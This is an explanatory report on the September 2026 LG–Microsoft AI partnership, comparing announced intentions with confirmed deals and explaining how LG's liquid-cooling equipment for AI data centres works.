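# The LG and Microsoft AI partnership of September 2026: data centers, physical AI and workplace AI

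## Who are LG and Microsoft, and how had they worked together before?

On 21 September 2026, Koo Kwang-mo, chairman of the South Korean business group LG, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Redmond, Washington, and the two agreed to broaden their companies' partnership in artificial intelligence. According to *LG, Microsoft step up AI partnership across data centers, physical AI* (Moon, 2026), the partnership covers data-center equipment, AI for factories and robots, and AI for office work, but LG announced no purchase orders, project locations, supply volumes or contract values.

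Koo and Nadella had not met before, according to LG, but their companies had worked together many times and had announced partnerships since at least 2020. Some of those partnerships led to products, but there is almost no public record of what came of others.

### A group of separate companies

LG dates from 1947 and made South Korea's first radio and television sets. LG says it now operates in more than 60 countries and takes in about $140 billion a year. Koo is chairman and chief executive of LG Corp., the holding company at the top of the group. The LG affiliates below it are separately run companies with their own products and customers. One of them, the battery maker LG Energy Solution, has its own listing on KOSPI, Seoul's main stock market, according to LG's company history. Koo deals with the affiliates largely through their chiefs. LG (2026) reported that he met about 40 of their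 top executives in Seoul in March 2026 to discuss strategy.

So the chairman can't make a sale just by shaking hands on a deal. If Microsoft wants a cooling machine, LG Electronics has to quote a price, build the machine and record the sale.

LG Electronics is the LG affiliate with the most at stake in the partnership. People abroad know it for televisions and washing machines, but it also makes chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool the water carrying heat out of a building) and the equipment that brings liquid coolant to individual servers. The group has built a joint offer called "One LG" around the company and took it to a Singapore trade fair in October 2025. LG Electronics' *LG Showcases Integrated Data Center Solutions at Data Center World Asia 2025* (2025) describes the offer as covering cooling, data-center design and energy. LG CNS, the group's IT services company, handles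 design, construction and operation. LG Energy Solution supplies batteries, including backup units that keep power flowing to the servers without interruption. A fourth affiliate, the telecoms operator LG Uplus, runs its own data centers, which makes it a customer and a convenient test site.

Microsoft could buy from LG and also sells to it. Like Amazon and Google, Microsoft is a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centers on the largest scale, and it is building more of them for AI. LG Electronics explained in *LG Makes Impressive Debut at Data Center World 2025* (2025) that AI data centers, which are full of servers with AI chips, use more electricity and give off more heat than ordinary ones because operators pack the racks more densely and the chips themselves use more power. The Investor, using figures from the research firm BloombergNEF, reported that Microsoft's electricity consumption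 rose 24 percent in a single year, and LG would like to serve that demand.

Microsoft sells computing power and AI models through Azure, its cloud service, and licenses office software such as Microsoft 365 and the AI assistant Copilot. LG companies use these products themselves and help other firms use them.

The 2026 agreement also covers physical AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world, for example in robots, vehicles and factory machines. LG's work on it includes training robots in simulation and building "digital twins", which are working computer models of whole factories. *NVIDIA and LG Group Build an AI Factory to Advance Physical AI* (Huang, 2026) describes both as part of a project that LG started with the chipmaker Nvidia, so Microsoft is not LG's only partner in physical AI.

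### Statements of intent and supply contracts

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intent that normally obliges neither side to buy or sell anything. A supply contract commits the seller to deliver particular goods on agreed terms and the buyer to pay for them.

News coverage often blurs the difference between a memorandum of understanding (MOU) and a sale. For example, The Asia Business Daily ran the headline *LG Electronics Signs Agreement to Supply HVAC Solutions* (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning) when LG Electronics had signed only an MOU with two companies and Wanju, a county in the southwest of South Korea. LG was "seeking to supply" cooling for a data center that nobody had yet built.

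In August 2025, by comparison, LG Electronics won the cooling work for a large AI data center already under construction in Jakarta. LG Electronics' *LG Expands AI Infrastructure Footprint Across Asia* (2025) names the city and lists the equipment LG will supply, from chillers to several types of air handler.

Since 2025, LG and Microsoft have favored the term "strategic partnership", which is even looser. It can cover a signed contract, an MOU or productive talks.

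### Cars, buildings and cloud software, 2020 to 2023

LG Electronics and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding in Las Vegas on 8 January 2020. Lee's *LG Electronics and Microsoft Strengthen B2B Partnership* mentions an earlier agreement to develop self-driving software but gives no details.

The 2020 MOU dealt mainly with cars and buildings. The companies planned to connect webOS Auto, LG's software for dashboard screens, to Microsoft's cloud platform for connected vehicles so that passengers could stream radio and video. Drivers would be able to ask about traffic or find a restaurant by talking to an LG assistant that used Microsoft's speech recognition. LG was also developing an Azure-based version of BECON, its system for controlling heating and cooling in large buildings.

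Both LG products survived into 2025. LG was still selling BECON in April, by then also as a control system for data-center cooling. In September, LG held a press conference on in-car entertainment at the Munich motor show and listed a marketing vice president from Microsoft's Xbox business among the speakers. But there is no clear public sign that a carmaker shipped the combined system or that anyone bought the Azure version of BECON, though either may have happened quietly as part of a larger contract. On the public evidence, no sale can be credited to the 2020 MOU.

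LG CNS has a better record of working with Microsoft. It formed a cloud partnership with Microsoft after adopting a "cloud first" strategy in 2019, and in December 2022 the two signed what LG CNS calls an integrated contract, as a basis for Azure projects in AI, business software, security and factory automation. Their top managers met in January 2023 and again in Redmond that April. At the second meeting, according to LG CNS's *마이크로소프트와 손잡고 AI, 클라우드 기반 DX 사업 확대* (2023), a Korean-language release, the company also reached an agreement with Microsoft's Korean arm on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for offering businesses the technology behind ChatGPT. LG CNS would build call-center systems and chatbots that use a company's own documents to answer questions, and Microsoft would provide advice and technical support.

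Two years later, LG CNS's *‘마이크로소프트 AI Tour in Seoul’ 참가 생성형 AI 혁신 사례 공개* (2025) described a working Azure-based search service for product designers at an unnamed manufacturing client ("Company A"). A designer types a question into a chat window, and the system answers from design manuals hundreds or thousands of pages long and from records of how colleagues solved earlier problems. LG CNS had also started a consulting program for companies adopting Copilot and set up a separate unit, the "MS Launch Center", staffed with Azure and AI specialists.

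It did not put a value on any of this, and claims about an anonymous client are hard to check. Still, a service in use and a standing team are more than the 2020 MOU is known to have produced. Both companies also had a clear commercial reason to work together. LG CNS earns fees for fitting Microsoft's products to its clients' needs, and Microsoft gets more Azure customers without having to buy anything from LG.

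### Agents and chillers, 2025

The two companies set out to change that in January 2025, when Cho Joo-wan, then chief executive of LG Electronics, announced a strategic partnership with Microsoft on the eve of CES, the Las Vegas electronics show. Cho had met Nadella at a Microsoft summit for chief executives in May 2024.

Most of the announcement concerned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The two companies would develop them for homes, cars, hotels and offices. LG's showpiece was Q9, a mobile hub for controlling the home that already used Microsoft's speech technology, and a later agent was planned to anticipate what its owner wanted. According to LG Electronics' *공감지능(AI)이 만드는 미래 일상을 한 편의 드라마로* (2025), Judson Althoff, Microsoft's chief commercial officer, then said on stage that the companies would also work together on heat management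 and chillers for the AI data centers Microsoft was building. His statement matters because most of the public information about the relationship comes from LG. But it described only a plan to cooperate, and LG gave no quantity or delivery date.

The consumer part reached buyers through LG's 2025 televisions. LG promised that the sets would have Copilot and an app for playing Xbox games, according to KED Global's *LG Electronics, Microsoft sign strategic partnership on AI agents* (2025), and it later advertised Copilot as one of their features. For 2026, LG paired Copilot with Google's Gemini, according to Residential Systems' *CES 2026 LG Demonstrates AI Innovation in Tune with You*.

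It is unclear whether Q9 ever went on general sale. Cho showed it in Seoul in March 2025, running on Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's Bing search. By January 2026, LG was presenting a different machine, a household robot named CLOiD, which it described as building on Q9 (LG Electronics, 2026).

The Seoul demonstration was part of a meeting between Cho and Nadella on 26 March 2025. Two weeks earlier, The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Joo-wan Meets Nadella... LG Electronics and Microsoft Strengthen Quantum Partnership* had predicted an expansion into quantum computing, citing industry sources. Cho's own account of the meeting covered AI agents, data centers and LG's plans in India, but not quantum computing.

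LG Electronics went further on data centers than it had in January. The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Ju-wan LG Electronics CEO "Discussing AI Joint Development Collaboration with MS* reported that the company had "agreed to provide cooling solutions" for Microsoft's data centers. Cho and Nadella also discussed adding backup power from LG Energy Solution and the operating experience of LG CNS, roughly the combination LG later called "One LG". LG gave no site, amount or price for the cooling. Read literally, the agreement was a sale, but that is hard to reconcile with what LG told its shareholders nine months later.

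### The Redmond showcase

On 1 December 2025, six LG organizations, including LG Electronics, LG Energy Solution, LG CNS and LG Uplus, held an "AIDC Tech Show" (AIDC stands for AI data center) at Microsoft's Redmond campus. LS Cable and LS Electric, power-equipment makers from the separate LS group, joined them. The companies pitched cooling, battery storage, systems for reusing waste heat and a way of distributing direct current to reduce power losses. Nadella met the heads of the affiliates. Maeil Business Newspaper's *LG executives discuss AI tech with Microsoft’s Nadella* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that Microsoft had responded well to both the technology and LG's proposal for a long-term partnership, but that no one had signed a deal.

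The Korea Economic Daily then reported, citing unnamed industry sources, that LG affiliates were set to supply key parts and software for Microsoft's AI data centers. LG Electronics shares rose 6.75 percent on the news within minutes of the market opening on 5 December, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *LG Electronics soars on data center talks with Microsoft*.

LG Electronics responded to the report in a regulatory filing the same day. It said that Microsoft and the LG affiliates were pursuing overall cooperation on data centers but had signed no specific deal at that time. Lee (2025) reported the statement for Reuters in *LG Elec says Microsoft and LG affiliates pursuing cooperation on data centres*. The filing is the most reliable document in this history because companies write press releases to attract attention, whereas here LG Electronics was telling the stock market, on the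 record, that a flattering report had overstated its progress with Microsoft.

LG Electronics had probably agreed with Microsoft in March to work towards supplying cooling, and was still working towards it in December. The filing and the March announcement could also both be accurate if LG meant only new deals and already had a smaller cooling order, but nothing public supports that.

### Did Microsoft already use LG cooling?

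Several websites state or imply that Microsoft had already installed LG equipment in its data centers. Most of these claims trace back to one sentence from April 2025, when LG was launching its data-center range at a trade show in Washington, D.C. *LG Debuts Data Center Cooling Solutions*, published by DC Post MEA, said that LG was "joining forces with Microsoft on AI data centers". Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to use LG Electronics cooling infrastructure in some AI data centers* turned this into a plan by Microsoft to deploy LG equipment in an unspecified number of future buildings, but noted that the companies had not announced the size or scope of the deal. *Microsoft Adopts LG Electronics Cooling Infrastructure* (Oladimeji, 2025) repeated much of that report under a headline that presented the plan as already carried out. None of these articles identifies a building with LG equipment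 in it.

LG's products at the time are also a reason for doubt. At the end of May 2025, LG Electronics had only just delivered its coolant distribution unit, which pumps liquid to the servers, to an LG Uplus data center for a trial, according to Financial News' *"Targeting Data Centers" LG Electronics Accelerates AIDC Liquid Cooling Solution Business* (2025). A hyperscaler would probably want to see the results before relying on the unit. LG had, however, been making chillers for years, and Data Center Dynamics mentions an earlier order for more than 100 of them, worth tens of millions of dollars, for a data-center project. But LG did not disclose a contract for an AI data center in the United States until September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, and there is no public sign that the customer was Microsoft.

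The strongest version of the claim came after the Redmond showcase. Introl's *LG-Microsoft Multi-Billion $ Cooling Deal* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells data-center services, says LG signed an agreement in December 2025 worth several billion dollars a year. Its first reference is a page on the market-analysis site EnkiAI, where another page, *LG Electronics’ Data Center Cooling Strategy 2025*, makes the same claim. Its second is the Data Center Dynamics report, which gives no dollar value and appeared in April, not in December as the post says. LG's filing of 5 December contradicts the story. LG is unlikely to have signed later that month, because a listed company would struggle to keep a contract of that size quiet, and in September 2026 Moon still described the December contacts as exploratory talks without a concrete agreement. The multi-billion-dollar deal is therefore best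 treated as false.

A small or confidential order is harder to rule out, because data-center operators often keep their suppliers' names private and a trial of a few chillers at a Microsoft site might not make the news. But there is no public evidence that LG equipment was in a Microsoft data center before 2026.

### Reading the next announcement

The terms used for the September 2026 meeting do little to distinguish it from earlier dealings between LG and Microsoft. Korean coverage, such as *LG, MS와 'AI 동맹' 강화 …구광모-나델라 美 회동* (이, 2026), reports that the two sides concluded a "strategic partnership", the term already used in January 2025, and held a "top management meeting", LG CNS's name for its sessions with Microsoft in 2023.

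A better guide to which parts of the new agreement will happen is which company has to pay for them. Copilot reached LG's televisions and Azure reached an LG CNS client because LG could do most of the work itself, and Microsoft was glad to have another outlet for its software. Sales of cooling equipment depend on Microsoft choosing LG over other suppliers, and a year of announcements and meetings had not produced a publicly confirmed purchase by the end of 2025. The software parts of the new agreement will therefore probably come first, and LG deserves little credit for the data-center part until somebody names a site or a quantity.

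There is one reason to be less skeptical this time. *LG chairman widens AI data center partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) reported that executives and working-level staff from both sides spent months after the showcase narrowing down where they would cooperate. No comparable work is on record between the January 2025 announcement and the showcase that December.

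## What did LG and Microsoft agree in September 2026?

LG and Microsoft agreed to look for business together in AI data centers, office work and physical AI. LG hopes to sell to Microsoft in data centers and has firmer plans to buy from Microsoft in the other two areas.

### The meeting

Koo and Nadella met at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond on Monday 21 September, local time. LG announced the result in Korea on 22 September, and some Korean reports, such as 박's *구광모, MS와 'AI 혈맹' 맺고 멕시코行…추석 연휴도 반납* (2026), give that date for the meeting.

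According to ZDNet Korea, which has the fullest account, Koo brought Kwon Bong-seok, LG's chief operating officer, and the heads of three affiliates: Lyu Jae-cheol of LG Electronics, Hong Bum-shik of LG Uplus and Hyun Shin-gyoon of LG CNS. Jeong Su-heon, who runs the group's research campus, LG Sciencepark, also came. The Electronic Times report used the term "strategic partnership".

The list does not include the head of LG Energy Solution, although the company makes the batteries that LG wants to put into data centers. The omission would fit a plan that starts with cooling, but the list is open-ended, so it may not be significant.

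The press reports name only Nadella on Microsoft's side. The other names would help show what the two companies discussed, because a manager who buys data center equipment would have come to discuss something different from a manager who sells Copilot licenses.

LG called it the first meeting between Koo and Nadella. Nadella had already met the heads of LG affiliates at the December 2025 showcase, The Asia Business Daily reported. Koo's presence was new, and as chairman he can push several affiliates to work on one customer together. Moon took the mix of executives as a sign of that group-level approach.

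### Data centers

The two companies will look for opportunities for LG to supply cooling, power and IT infrastructure as Microsoft builds more data centers around the world.

LG Electronics would first supply high-capacity cooling for AI data centers that Microsoft is building at "key strategic locations", which could mean almost any site. Prefabricated data centers, which crews assemble from factory-built modules, would follow in the medium to long term. Power equipment is in the general list but not in the timetable, so it is unclear whether LG expects to sell it with the cooling, as part of the prefabricated data centers or at another time.

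Reports differ on how close the cooling business is to a sale. Nam writes that the companies will concentrate on "supplying" the equipment in the short term, which on its own suggests that deliveries are about to begin. 이 of ZDNet Korea writes that they plan to make opportunities to supply it more concrete, and Moon writes of near-term "discussions". These two reports describe a stage before any order, and they are more likely to be right, since LG has not announced one. Nam also writes, one paragraph earlier, that the companies will "explore" the opportunities.

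LG's aim is more ambitious. According to 이, it intends to supply the key equipment reliably and establish itself as a real supply partner in Microsoft's expansion. Microsoft has not publicly given LG that status.

The wording on cooling is, if anything, weaker than in March 2025, when LG Electronics reportedly "agreed to provide" it. Perhaps LG had become more careful after its stock-market filing in December 2025. But the newer plan does set an order of work, starting with one type of equipment.

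### Office work

In the part of the agreement that LG calls "AI transformation", LG is the customer. It plans to give its office staff Microsoft's AI and cloud products, including Microsoft 365 E7, a software package with Copilot. LG says this will happen soon, and there is no separate later stage.

Besides handing out the tools, LG plans to design a working environment that takes account of security, cost and day-to-day operation, and to settle on a "way of working with AI". This work falls to LG's own managers and depends little on Microsoft.

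It is not clear who will get the software. Nam attributes the plan to LG Electronics and says it covers the "entire knowledge workforce globally". 이 attributes it to LG and says it covers office staff across the company, which could mean LG Electronics or the whole group. The difference matters a lot to Microsoft because it charges for this kind of software per user. Neither report gives the number of users, the price or the start date.

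Even so, this is the firmest of LG's plans, because LG has named the product and the kind of employee who will use it, and the main decision is its own. But LG has not said that it has signed a license contract.

### Physical AI

LG, again as the customer, plans to develop and train its AI models for manufacturing, logistics and mobility on Microsoft's cloud to speed up the work. The two companies would also combine their infrastructure and platforms to build a "data flywheel", in which data from factories improve the models and the factories then use the improved models.

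LG's plan to use the cloud is its own, like its plan for office software, but vaguer. LG has not named a factory or a model, or said how much computing it will buy. The flywheel needs contributions from both companies, and neither has said publicly who will build which part or who will control the data. There is no timetable for any of it.

LG's plan for a data flywheel to train robots predates the September announcement with Microsoft. LG Electronics (2026) had announced one a month earlier, on Nvidia's development platform. The two projects may fit together, for instance if LG runs Nvidia's tools on Microsoft's cloud, but LG hasn't explained how they relate.

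### "Signed" or "discussed"?

The accounts differ most over what happened at the meeting. The Korean ones tend to use the verb 체결하다, which means to conclude or sign and is the usual word for contracts and treaties. 이 of ZDNet Korea and 이 of the Electronic Times both used this verb in reporting that LG said it had concluded a strategic partnership, so the wording probably came from the company. The headlines used stronger language, with "AI alliance" in the Electronic Times and "blood alliance" in 박's article.

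The English-language reports use more cautious language. Nam, relying on a LinkedIn post by LG Electronics, writes that Koo and Nadella "discussed" strategic collaboration. Moon describes them as "agreeing" on a broader partnership but calls the result a framework for future business.

These versions are broadly consistent, and the ZDNet Korea article contains both. In its first sentence LG concludes a partnership, and in its second the two companies discuss opportunities for cooperation. They largely agreed to keep looking for business, which is less than the first sentence alone suggests.

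It is also unclear whether anybody signed a document. A month earlier, in August, Koo and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an MOU in California, according to *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year* (Nam, 2026). LG tied that partnership to a humanoid robot due in the first quarter of 2027. The reports from Redmond mention neither a named document nor a dated product. Koo and Nadella may have signed something that LG chose not to describe, but on the public evidence, the Microsoft agreement is even looser than the Nvidia MOU.

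Nearly everything known about the terms comes from LG. Newspapers took their pictures of Koo and Nadella from LG Electronics' LinkedIn post, but the original post is hard to find through a search, so its exact wording is hard to check against the reports. Microsoft does not appear to have published its own statement or described what it intends to buy, if anything. In January 2025, by contrast, a senior Microsoft executive spoke about chillers at an LG event. Still, Nadella posed for the photograph, and there is little reason to doubt that the meeting took place or that the three subjects came up.

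### What LG left out

LG disclosed no order, location, volume or contract value for the data-center part of the agreement. A location would show that the companies had a particular building in mind, and a volume would show whether they planned a trial of a few machines or regular sales.

The reports don't say how long the partnership will last, either. "Medium to long term" describes when the companies might discuss prefabricated data centers, and the reports mention no end date, review date or deadline for the first cooling order. It would therefore be hard to say the agreement had failed even if LG had sold nothing to Microsoft by the end of 2027, because the two companies could still be exploring opportunities.

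LG is plainly free to work with Nvidia, since it announced business with both Nvidia and Microsoft on the same day. But it is also not public whether Microsoft has promised LG any preference over other makers of cooling equipment, such as a guaranteed share of orders or a first chance to bid. Without such a promise, LG would have to win each project on price, performance and delivery, much as it would have before the meeting.

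The companies may also have settled some of these points privately during the months of talks before the meeting. But the public description was no more specific five weeks later. 서울신문's *글로벌 빅테크들과 ‘AI 동맹’ 속도 내는 LG* (2026), a newspaper article from late October, still summed up the Microsoft partnership as cooperation in three fields.

### The share price

According to a market-data aggregator, LG Electronics shares rose 5.9 percent on 22 September and fell 2.1 percent the next day, which would be a gain of about 3.7 percent over the two days. Press reports do not seem to confirm either figure, so both are best treated as approximate.

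김 (2026), in *[특징주] LG전자, 엔비디아 냉각솔루션 파트너 등재에 3%대 강세*, reported that LG Electronics shares were up 7,500 won, or 3.59 percent, on the morning of 28 September. That puts the previous close, on the last trading day before the Chuseok holiday, at about 209,000 won. The shares had traded as high as 226,000 won on 7 September, according to Financial News' *LG Electronics Gains More Than 11% on News of U.S. Subsidiary’s Nasdaq* (2026). Whatever effect the meeting had on the price, the shares closed below that high before the holiday.

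The Microsoft news can't explain all of the rise on 22 September, because investors also learned that day that Nvidia had approved LG Electronics' large coolant distribution unit for data centers built to Nvidia's design. 조 (2026), in *LG전자 대용량 CDU, 엔비디아 AI 팩토리 규격 승인*, reported the approval at 8:24 a.m., before regular trading opened in Seoul at 9:00. ZDNet Korea published its article on the Microsoft meeting at 9:28. Other outlets may have reported the meeting earlier, but investors could have bought the shares at the opening because of the Nvidia approval, without having heard about the meeting.

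News about either Nvidia or Microsoft can move LG Electronics shares. They rose on 28 September after a report that Nvidia had listed LG Electronics as a cooling partner in its official partner program, with no new announcement about Microsoft. Their jump in December 2025 followed the premature report of a Microsoft deal. The two pieces of news on 22 September also reinforce each other, since a cooling unit approved by Nvidia should be easier to sell to any company that fills its data centers with Nvidia chips. Some investors were probably buying on both.

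A 5.9 percent move is also not very large for this company in 2026. The shares were up more than 11 percent in early trading on 7 September because a robotics subsidiary, Bear Robotics, was reportedly seeking a Nasdaq listing. Earlier in the year, The Investor reported that they rose 29.86 percent in one day, to 380,500 won, when investors hoped that Huang would visit Korea and might meet Koo. By the close before Chuseok, the shares had fallen about 45 percent from that level, although Koo had by then met both Huang and Nadella.

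## How would LG's equipment cool an AI data center?

Cooling comes first in LG's plan for Microsoft. LG makes equipment for nearly every step in moving heat from an AI chip to the outdoor air. Most of this equipment moves the heat in liquid, because AI chips now give off more heat than air can carry away.

### Why air is no longer enough

In an ordinary data center, fans inside the servers blow hot air into the room, and indoor cooling units remove heat from the air, often with cold water. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter anatomy part 2 cooling systems* describes this as a common design in buildings where companies rent space.

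AI servers produce too much heat for air cooling. Microsoft runs Nvidia's GB300 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the AI computing. *Reimagining AI at scale* (Waqar, 2025) puts the heat from one rack at about 136 kilowatts. Each GPU uses about 1.4 kilowatts, as much as a small electric heater, so the GPUs account for about 100 of the 136. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks produce even more heat, with a maximum design power of 227 kilowatts, according to the company.

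How much fluid it takes to remove that heat follows from a short formula:

heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat, the energy that warms one kilogram of a substance by 1 °C, is about 4,186 joules for water and 1,005 for air. If the fluid warms by 10 °C on its way through a 136-kilowatt rack, cooling the rack would take a little over 3 liters of water a second, or about 13.5 kilograms of air a second, which fills more than 11 cubic meters. To push that much air through the front of a standard cabinet, 60 centimeters wide and about 2 meters high, the fans would have to produce a wind of more than 30 kilometers an hour, and electronics block most of the cabinet's front.

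Microsoft reached the same conclusion in *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025): "Traditional air cooling can't handle the density of modern AI hardware." The research firm TrendForce expects liquid to cool about 60 percent of AI chips in 2027, up from 14 percent in 2024, according to PCWPlus' *2,6 MW-os AI-adatközponti hűtőrendszert minősített az Nvidia az LG-től*.

Data centers still use air for cooling away from the chip. In its older air-cooled halls, Microsoft attaches radiators to the GB300 racks. Liquid carries heat from the chips to the radiators, which release it into the room.

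### From the chip to the outside air

A cold plate, a metal plate with coolant flowing through it, sits on each of the hottest chips. The cold plate that LG showed in Washington in April has "skived" fins, thin blades shaved from a block of metal, which give the coolant more surface to touch (LG Electronics, 2026). Microsoft's GB300 racks use a treated mixture of water and glycol, an antifreeze, as the coolant.

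The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). There it passes along one side of a set of thin metal walls while the building's water passes along the other. Heat crosses the walls but the liquids never mix, so dirt in the building's pipes can't clog the narrow channels of the cold plates. Pumps in the CDU then send the cooled liquid back to the servers.

The facility water carries the heat to a chiller. A chiller is necessary whenever the outside air is too warm, because heat won't flow by itself from water at 25 °C to summer air at 35 °C. Inside it, a refrigerant evaporates at low pressure and takes up heat from the water. A compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air. The vapor releases its heat to that air, turns back into liquid and returns through a valve that lowers its pressure. The compressor uses most of the chiller's electricity, so the easiest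 way to save energy is to run it less.

Nvidia's newest racks may reduce demand for the chillers LG sells, because Nvidia designed them to take water as warm as 45 °C. In many climates, a dry cooler (an outdoor radiator with fans and no compressor) can supply water at that temperature. An operator who relied on dry coolers would still need CDUs, and might keep some chillers for the hottest days and for equipment that needs cooler air.

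### How many racks can one CDU serve?

Take a CDU that removes 2.5 megawatts, or 2.5 million joules a second, with water that warms by 10 °C:

2,500,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 60 kilograms a second

That is about 60 liters a second, enough to fill a bathtub in two or three seconds. A real unit may pump less, which saves pumping power but makes the coolant hotter when it leaves the chips. The 2-megawatt CDU in *nVent Google Project Deschutes 5.0 CDU, CX121 liquid cooling for AI data* (2026) moves 500 gallons a minute, or about 32 kilograms a second. If the liquid were pure water, it would warm by about 15 °C.

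The number of racks a CDU can serve is its capacity divided by the heat one rack produces. A 2.5-megawatt unit could serve 18 GB300 racks or 11 Vera Rubin racks. The table gives the same estimate for the three sizes for which LG has sought Nvidia's approval.

| CDU capacity | GB300 racks (136 kW each) | Vera Rubin racks (227 kW each) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 600 kW | 4 | 2 |
| 1 MW | 7 | 4 |
| 2.6 MW | 19 | 11 |

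These are upper limits, because operators keep some capacity in reserve. The GB300 figures also assume that all the heat goes into the liquid, but a little escapes into the air.

LG's largest unit is an in-row CDU, which stands among the racks and serves a group of them. The alternative is an in-rack CDU, a small unit inside each cabinet. Nam reports that in-row CDUs work better in high-density data centers. They free space in the cabinets and leave fewer machines to maintain. In-rack units suit an operator who is adding only a few AI racks. The failure of an in-rack unit affects only one rack, but the failure of a large CDU can affect ten or more, so the in-row design needs spare pumps or a second unit.

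Large CDUs also need more pipework, which is partly why LG signed an MOU with the installer GS Neotek in November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *LG Electronics, GS Neotek Sign MOU on AI Data Center Liquid Cooling* (2026), the partners argue that separate contracts for equipment and installation can leave it unclear who guarantees that the system works.

### LG's three units, and a missing tenth of a megawatt

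LG's 600-kilowatt CDU was the first to pass Nvidia's tests, in July 2026. LG Electronics (2026) says the unit is designed to hold the coolant's temperature to within 0.25 °C, and it has leak detection and "virtual sensors", software that estimates readings from other measurements. LG intends it to work alongside existing air cooling, so it would suit a data center adding some AI racks to a hall of ordinary servers.

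The 1-megawatt unit met Nvidia's standards in September. LG had shown a 1.4-megawatt unit in April, and it is unclear how the two are related. They could be the same machine, because a cooling unit's name doesn't always match its rated capacity. For example, the data sheet for LiquidStack's *CDU-1MW Coolant Distribution Unit* (2026) lists a capacity of 1,350 kilowatts.

Sources disagree about the cooling capacity of the largest CDU. Nam gives 2.5 megawatts, and LG used that number in July when it listed the approvals it planned to seek. But LG's release of 22 September has 2.6 megawatts in its title, as Voltgrid News notes, while the page's web address still has 2.5. A week later LG exhibited a 2.6-megawatt CDU in Singapore, according to *LG전자, '모듈형 냉각' 앞세워 AI 데이터센터 시장 공략* (황, 2026). Both figures almost certainly refer to the same machine, and 2.6 is the better one because it is LG's latest.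 The extra 0.1 megawatts would cool less than half a Vera Rubin rack.

LG also plans a 4-megawatt model, which on paper could serve 17 Vera Rubin racks.

### What Nvidia's approval means

Nvidia checked the 600-kilowatt CDU against more than 100 criteria, which LG says cover cooling performance, reliability and "failover", the ability to keep running when a part fails. Failover matters because liquid-cooled racks heat up fast. If the loop for one 136-kilowatt rack held 100 liters of water, that water would warm by 10 °C in about half a minute if the CDU stopped removing heat while the coolant kept circulating.

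Nautilus Data Technologies, an American competitor, tested a CDU against more than 100 of Nvidia's requirements. The unit removed over 4.1 megawatts of heat with both pumps working and 3.2 megawatts with one pump's worth of capacity held in reserve, according to Pangaea Ventures' *Nautilus Named NVIDIA AI Factory Infrastructure Partner*. The coolant came within 2 °C of the facility water's temperature, a gap that engineers call the approach. A smaller approach lets the building run warmer water and still keep the chips cool enough.

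LG announced that its unit had passed but did not publish comparable measurements. The news reports also don't say whether the unit's 2.6-megawatt capacity accounts for a spare pump. Accounting for one changed the Nautilus machine's capacity by almost a megawatt, so comparing CDUs by their headline capacity is risky.

LG's two smaller units don't have a further approval, "DSX Ready". DSX is Nvidia's design platform for AI data centers, and Nvidia says DSX Ready products meet its requirements for their category. One requirement for a CDU is a capacity of at least 2.3 megawatts, according to Nam. That is just enough for ten Vera Rubin racks at full power.

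Carrier, Motivair and LiquidStack had Nvidia-approved CDUs before LG received its first approval, according to 조's *엔비디아 '입장권' 딴 LG전자…AI 냉각 글로벌 강점은 '칩 투 칠러'* (2026). Nautilus Data Technologies (2026) announced in August that it had the first CDU approved in Nvidia's "Large-Scale" class, which now also includes LG's 2.6-megawatt unit. Vertiv, a big American maker of data-center equipment, has a 2.3-megawatt DSX Ready unit, according to Gadgets Magazine's *VERTIV COOLCHIP CDU 2300 QUALIFIES AS NVIDIA DSX READY FOR AI FACTORIES* (2026).

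A buyer can be fairly confident that an approved CDU will work with Nvidia's racks, and LG expects this to shorten the checks that hyperscalers make before they order. But a buyer can't tell from the approval how well the machine will work after five years, how many LG can build in a month or what each will cost. Approval also doesn't oblige Nvidia, Microsoft or anyone else to buy one.

Outsiders know little about how Nvidia runs such programs. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, had to interview operators to learn how an earlier certification for buildings worked.

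### Oil-free chillers and free cooling

The chiller LG promotes most for AI data centers is an air-cooled, oil-free centrifugal model. "Air-cooled" means that the chiller releases its heat straight into the outside air, and it can serve liquid-cooled servers.

In an ordinary compressor, oil lubricates the bearings that hold the spinning shaft. Some of the oil can escape into the refrigerant, coat the inside of the heat exchangers and slow the flow of heat. LG's oil-free compressor has magnetic bearings, which hold the shaft without touching it, so there is less friction and no oil to change. LG makes these compressors itself. According to Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Accelerates Expansion of AI Data Center HVAC Business*, it has also developed gas-foil compressors, in which the shaft rides on a thin film of gas.

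The new chiller can also use "free cooling", which means using cold outdoor air to reduce the need for the compressor. In the usual version, pumps send water through outdoor coils when the air is cold enough. LG's version circulates the chiller's own refrigerant between the water and the outside air, running the compressor as little as possible, so it doesn't need a separate outdoor water circuit. LG offers the same feature on a smaller scroll chiller, according to ACHR News' *Comprehensive thermal and power solutions from LG aim to meet critical energy*.

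Free cooling still uses electricity to run fans, and the savings depend on the weather and the water temperature. A chiller in Sweden can use it for far more of the year than one in Singapore, and a data center that accepts warm water can use it on mild days as well as cold ones.

### Immersion cooling

LG is also developing immersion cooling, in which whole servers sit in a tank of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. The fluid touches every component, so the servers don't need cold plates or fans. But the oils used for this hold about half as much heat per kilogram as water, so by the formula above, a tank needs about twice the flow to remove the same heat at the same temperature rise.

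LG depends on partners for much of its immersion cooling technology. Green Revolution Cooling (GRC), an American specialist, provides the tanks, and SK Enmove, a Korean lubricant maker, is developing the fluid with LG. Jo (2026) reports in *LG Electronics, SK Enmove team up on AI data center cooling* that LG and SK Enmove widened their partnership in September 2026 and will also study immersion cooling for batteries and electric-car parts.

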